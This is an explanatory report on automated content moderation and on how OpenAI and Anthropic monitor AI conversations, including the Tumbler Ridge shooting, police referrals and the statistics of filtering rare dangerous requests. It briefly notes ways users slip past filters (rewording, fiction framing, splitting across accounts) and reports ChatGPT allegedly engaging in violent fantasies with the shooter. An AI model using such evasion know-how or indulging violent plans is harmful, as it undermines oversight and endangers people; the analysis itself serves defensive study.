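Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that automated systems now decide essentially every item in the areas they cover, except where the law requires a person to decide. The remaining moderators now mostly measure the software's accuracy. They judge a sample of the posts it has decided and estimate how often it was right.

Judging a sample of the software's removals takes far fewer people than judging them all. If software removes 100 million posts a month, moderators would need about 833,000 hours to judge every one at 30 seconds each, which is a month's work for roughly 6,600 people. To estimate a precision of around 90% to within one percentage point, they would need to judge about 3,500 posts. Even a separate estimate for each of ten rules in each of 24 languages would require only 840,000 posts, or a month's work for 56 people.

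But the 56 people directly correct very few of the software's mistakes. If 10% of the removals are wrong, ten million users have lost a post unfairly, and the sample will contain about 84,000 of those posts. The other users have to appeal or rely on the platform to improve the software. The estimate also leaves out posts that the software should have removed but didn't.

Measurement is also easy to neglect, because few people notice if a platform checks half as many of its decisions, whereas users soon complain if it stops reviewing their reports. When Facebook had to choose in 2020, it gave up some of its prevalence figures to keep removing posts. According to heise online, employees now say that Meta lacks adequate measures of how well its language models perform, which Meta disputes.

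If the people auditing the software apply the same wrong interpretation of the rules as the software does, appeals may not expose the error. Agarwal and colleagues point out that appeals reviewers may make the same mistake and reject valid complaints, so the audit and the appeals will seem to confirm each other.

### What automation gains and loses

Speed is the clearest gain, since a model can judge a post before anyone has seen it. A model can also take on extra work in a particular language overnight, whereas hiring and training people takes months. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with the roughly 80 languages it covered before. For someone whose language had no moderator, an imperfect model may be a real improvement.

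Software can also be more consistent, since a single model is more likely than a group of moderators to treat two nearly identical posts the same way. Trained readers in Tonneau and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral, so the outcome for a post could depend on who reviewed it. Automation also spares moderators from watching the violent videos it handles without human review.

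Automation also leaves platforms with fewer new examples of human decisions. Meta trains its language models on past decisions by human reviewers. If people handle 10% of requests instead of all of them, a queue that produced 10,000 human decisions a month will produce 1,000, and a new code word that would have appeared in 50 of them will appear in about five. Language models need fewer examples than older classifiers because a platform can explain a new rule to them in words, but someone still has to notice that the code word exists.

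Moderators also bring local knowledge. A reviewer who lives in Dhaka may know that a politician's nickname has become an insult weeks before that usage appears in any training data. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), from the civil society network APC, argues that losing such staff can threaten public safety in countries where online abuse has already led to violence.

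APC cites X as a warning. One campaign group found that slurs against gay and transgender people on the platform rose by about 60% after Elon Musk took over and cut staff. X also reinstated banned accounts and changed its rules, so the increase can't be attributed to the cuts alone. APC acknowledges that moderation in these markets was understaffed and slow before the change. The fair comparison is between the new models and the few overworked people they replace.

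The third loss is an independent opinion. A tired moderator and a classifier make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. If one language model flags a post, a second copy answers the review request and a third handles the appeal, all three decisions rest on the same model's judgment. The DSA bars platforms in the EU from deciding complaints by automation alone, but a person who sees the model's verdict first may just agree with it.

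### One error, a million times

A thousand moderators and one model can have the same average error rate and still fail differently. Suppose a harmless phrase becomes popular and appears in a million reported posts. If 5% of moderators mistake it for a threat, they remove about 50,000 posts. Their colleagues leave the other 950,000 up, and the disagreement alerts the platform to a problem. If the model misclassifies the phrase as a threat, it may remove all million posts, and a consistency check finds nothing wrong because the decisions all agree.

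The mistakes would also be concentrated on some users rather than spread randomly across all of them. A model that misreads one dialect will keep removing posts by people who speak it. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals, which shows that errors can multiply quickly even without a new kind of model.

One advantage of shared errors is that once somebody finds the mistake, the platform can correct the model in one place, rerun it on the posts it removed and restore the harmless ones without waiting for appeals. Retraining a thousand moderators takes longer, and some will forget what they were taught. Shared errors are most dangerous before somebody notices them, and cutting human review tends to lengthen that period.

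### Checks before cutting human review

A platform can find many of these problems before it dismisses any moderators. The first step is to have the model and the moderators judge the same posts, with only the moderators' decisions taking effect. The trial should last long enough to include an unusual event, such as an election or a riot, because a quiet month would test the model only on posts like those it was trained on.

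The platform then needs a blind comparison. When the model and the moderator disagree, an expert judges the post without knowing who gave which answer. Here is an invented result for 10,000 posts in one language and under one rule:

| | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Both right | 8,880 |
| Only the model right | 450 |
| Only the moderator right | 350 |
| Both wrong | 320 |

The moderators made 770 mistakes and the model made 670, which is 13% fewer. The margin of error on that difference of 100 is about 55 either way, so the model is probably better. With 1,000 posts, the same error rates would give a difference of 10 and a margin of about 17, so the platform couldn't tell which was better. Experts have to judge the 800 posts on which the moderators and the model disagreed. They also have to judge a random sample of the posts on which the two agreed, since that is the only way to find shared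 mistakes.

Testing each of ten rules separately in 24 languages, with 10,000 posts per test, would require 2.4 million human decisions, plus the experts' time. That is a month's work for about 160 moderators, or roughly 1% of the 15,000 that Meta has reported worldwide. The platform could then, for example, automate spam decisions in English while keeping people on threats in Maltese, a choice that an average across all languages can't support.

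After the switch to automation, moderators should keep judging a random sample of posts without seeing the model's answers. The platform has to keep this sample away from the people who train the model and replace it regularly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that software tuned on a known test set will look better than it is. Some of the people judging the sample should have local knowledge and come from outside the moderation team, since they are less likely to miss the same things the team does.

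Finally, the platform should decide in advance what results would make it return posts to human review, such as a sharp rise in mistakes in any one language. A rise in the success rate of appeals can serve as a second warning, as it would have at YouTube in 2020, when that rate doubled in a single quarter.

Returning to human review also requires trained moderators. YouTube could do it within about six months because it had sent its moderators home without disbanding the teams. A platform that has ended its vendors' contracts would have to recruit and train new moderators while the faulty model kept making decisions. A platform can avoid this by keeping a small trained team for each major language and giving it real cases every week to stay in practice.

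## Applying the method to AI requests and outputs

AI companies check how people use their services in much the same order as platforms check posts. The main difference is that a platform usually judges a post that other people can see, while an AI company has to judge a request, an answer or a whole conversation that normally only one user has read.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic check conversations

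OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT use. OpenAI uses classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models to look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess flagged accounts and conversations, along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss a case, find a violation or send the case for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious violations and tries to find their other accounts. It investigates a few cases in depth and tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal.

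CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes an older OpenAI post saying that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. If 50 people each spent six hours a day reviewing, at ten minutes per conversation, they could read 1,800 conversations a day. The real numbers are not public, but a small team can keep up only if the software flags very few conversations.

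Anthropic uses versions of its Claude models as its classifiers. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can monitor a conversation simultaneously in real time, each looking for a different harm. The company also compares uploaded images with fingerprints (hashes) of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the US child-protection centre NCMEC in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material.

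Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same period. Earlier editions of the page give 1.45 million for the previous half-year (Anthropic, January 2026) and 690,000 for the one before (Anthropic, August 2025). Bans rose sixteenfold in a year, but dangerous use may not have grown as much, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a reason for a ban. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. If all the successful appeals were against bans from that half-year and were rightly granted, at least 0.37% of those bans were wrong.

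Neither company's page gives the number of conversations that people opened, so nobody can calculate coverage from them.

Some misuse is visible only across many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on a cluster of accounts promoting a fake think tank. Software can summarise conversations and group similar summaries, so that an employee reads one paragraph about 3,000 conversations instead of opening them. This protects users' privacy and can expose a campaign whose messages look harmless one at a time. But a single conversation about an attack may not resemble any others closely enough to be grouped with them.

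### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Over several days in June 2025, a woman later suspected of a shooting in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

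OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

The software had picked this account out from those of hundreds of millions of users, and people had read the messages. At that stage, the outcome depended on the threshold for calling the police, so a better filter or a larger review team would have made little difference.

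Reviewers at OpenAI also did not know that police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral might have let officers combine what they knew with what she had written. But nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack, since police had already intervened.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT engaged in violent fantasies with her in the months before the shooting.

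OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. They no longer require a user to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

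Some of the new criteria were already in place before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had introduced them and got no answer. The date matters because a company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to old cases. In March, the minister asked OpenAI to do this by reassessing everything it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He later said the company would do so, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

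### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of those numbers.

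A referral can lead to detention for the person reported. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being conditionally released. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, they could not have seen whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction.

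A lower threshold would produce more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose an AI company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone. If it reported all 10,000, one report in 1,000 would concern a future attacker. If experts could narrow the list to 500 and keep eight of the ten, the rate would rise to about one in 60. Police might have time to follow up 500 reports, but the experts would have dismissed the other two attackers.

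Canada has no settled rule on where to draw this line. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, noted that age limits for chatbots wouldn't determine what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) would rather have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than report more users. A government bill introduced in June would require crisis protocols for violence as well as self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). In late September the prime minister said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

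Anthropic also reports some users. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals in six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for making them.

### Which platform methods carry over

The Wall Street Journal compares OpenAI's dilemma with social platforms' long debate over when to report users to the police. Anthropic's DSA report suggests the comparison has a limit, since it says the EU's reporting templates are "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The rest of the comparison in this table is inferred from how the two kinds of service work.

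| Platform method | Why it works for posts | On an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | people share copies of the same file | works for uploads, but answers vary |
| Classifiers | software can score every post | works, and can stop an answer before anyone reads it |
| User reports | somebody sees the post and objects | rare, because the only reader may have wanted the answer |
| Ranking by views | a larger audience usually means more harm | there is no audience to count |
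| Removal after posting | much of the harm comes later | often too late |
| Random samples | the platform can read what it samples | privacy and no-retention terms leave gaps |
| Appeals | users notice removals and contest them | works for bans, but not for harmful answers that users wanted |

AI companies have some advantages over social media platforms. A model's answer passes through the company's systems before the user sees it, so the model can refuse or a classifier can block it. The company can also read the messages that led up to a request, whereas a platform often has only the finished post. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

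Users can contest these decisions only if they know about them. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A hidden downgrade resembles a hidden demotion on a social network, and EU law requires large platforms to disclose demotions.

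User reports lose the most value when applied to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a scam has no reason to report it for doing so. The victim may report the scam, but probably to a bank or social network that can't tell which model wrote it. Outside evidence can still help when a harmful output is public, as with the posts that led OpenAI to the Russian accounts.

AI requests have no audience to count, so a company has to rank the review queue another way. It could multiply the probability that a request is dangerous by the harm it might do and the chance that the user will act on it. All three are much harder to estimate than views. A novelist and a would-be attacker can ask the same question, and there are too few attackers to learn from. The user's other conversations may help, since OpenAI says some risks become clear only over time.

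Hash matching accounted for 84% of Anthropic's child-safety reports because people upload copies of known images. But if a thousand users ask for the same forbidden instructions, the model may word each answer differently, so a moderator's judgement of one answer won't automatically apply to the rest. When people copy a request from a forum because it gets past the safeguards, matching can still catch it, at least until someone rewords it.

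Sampling is harder partly because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Meta leaves private messages out of its prevalence measure, and most AI conversations are private in the same sense. Some business customers also have contracts that stop the AI company from keeping their requests. If these customers sent 30% of all requests, a random sample of stored conversations would provide no evidence about that 30%. Software could still score those requests as they arrived, but no reviewer could check its decisions afterwards.

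AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, leave even less time for review. A platform that removes a harmful post after three hours may still prevent most of its views. An agent can send 500 fraudulent emails in ten minutes, and banning the account three hours later doesn't recall them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, and developers have to rely more on blocking when the system is an agent.

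A company could hold an agent's riskiest actions until a person approves them. If agents took 100 million actions a day and software held one in 10,000, reviewers would have to judge 10,000 actions a day while users waited. Asking the user to approve an action is quicker and catches the agent's mistakes, but it won't stop a user who wants to commit fraud.

### One hundred dangerous requests in a billion

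Suppose users send an AI company a billion requests a day, 100 of them are dangerous, and reviewers can open 10,000. These figures are invented.

| How the company chooses requests | Dangerous requests found | Harmless requests opened | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.001 a day, or one every 1,000 days | about 10,000 a day | almost 100 a day |
| With a filter that catches half | 50 a day | 9,950 a day | 50 a day |

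The filter makes review 50,000 times more productive, even though 99.5% of what it flags is harmless. It wrongly flags only about one harmless request in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce about a million false alarms a day. Reviewers who checked 10,000 random flags a day would then find only one dangerous request every two days, so the company would also need a good way to rank the flags.

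The number of reviewers needed depends on how much they read for each request. At 30 seconds per request, 14 people with six productive hours each could read all 10,000 in a day. But OpenAI says its staff consider the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. If that takes ten minutes per request, the same work needs 278 people. Each would review about 36 cases a day and find a dangerous one roughly every five or six working days. People who see so few real cases may start dismissing them too quickly. If reviewers recognised 80% of the dangerous requests, they would find 40 a day instead of 50.

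The company also has no practical way to count the 50 requests that the filter misses. If reviewers opened 10,000 random requests every day for a year, they would most likely find nothing dangerous. By the rule for samples without violations, the company could conclude from 3.65 million harmless requests only that there were probably fewer than about 820 dangerous ones a day. It couldn't tell whether its filter caught half of the dangerous requests or an eighth.

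In a better test, employees would write 1,000 dangerous requests and see how many the filter flags. If it flagged 500, the company could estimate its recall on requests of that kind at 50%, give or take three percentage points. The company could repeat the test after every change to the filter. But the test covers only tricks that employees have thought of, and recall could be far lower on requests that use new ones.

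Reviewing accounts instead of single requests makes it easier to catch people who send many dangerous requests. If five people sent 20 dangerous requests each, and the filter had an independent 50% chance of catching each request, it would almost certainly flag all five people. If 100 people sent one request each, it would miss about half of them. But assuming independence is optimistic. Someone who has found wording that the filter doesn't recognise may get all 20 requests past it, and someone who spreads them across 20 accounts may look like 20 different people.

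### Frequent harms and rare ones

Platform methods look much better when the harm is common and moderate. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for something like fake product reviews, which makes a million a day. A daily random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten of them, so the company could estimate the total to within 10% after about 38 days. A filter that caught half of these requests would prevent roughly half of the harm, and each one it missed would do little damage. People who produce fake reviews for a living also have to keep sending requests, so the filter has many chances to catch them. The company could measure whether a new filter worked and correct it if it didn't.

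For severe harms, a 50% catch rate is much less reassuring. Fifty dangerous requests would still get through every day, and one of them could contribute to more harm than all the fake reviews combined. The filter might also reduce the danger by less than half, because the people it missed would include those who hid their intentions most carefully.

Rare cases aren't always hard to find. The Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote openly about gun violence for several days, and the software flagged her. If she had presented each message as part of a novel or spread them across several accounts, reviewers might never have seen them. The case is good evidence that triage can find a rare user who writes openly, but it provides little evidence about whether triage can find users who hide what they are doing.

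Companies can reduce their dependence on review by restricting what the model tells every user. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would stop reconstructing past mass attacks and give less detail about the people who carried them out, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as Constantin reports. Such a rule doesn't require a filter to recognise dangerous users or a reviewer to guess their intentions. But historians and journalists also get less detail, and the model still has to recognise disguised requests.
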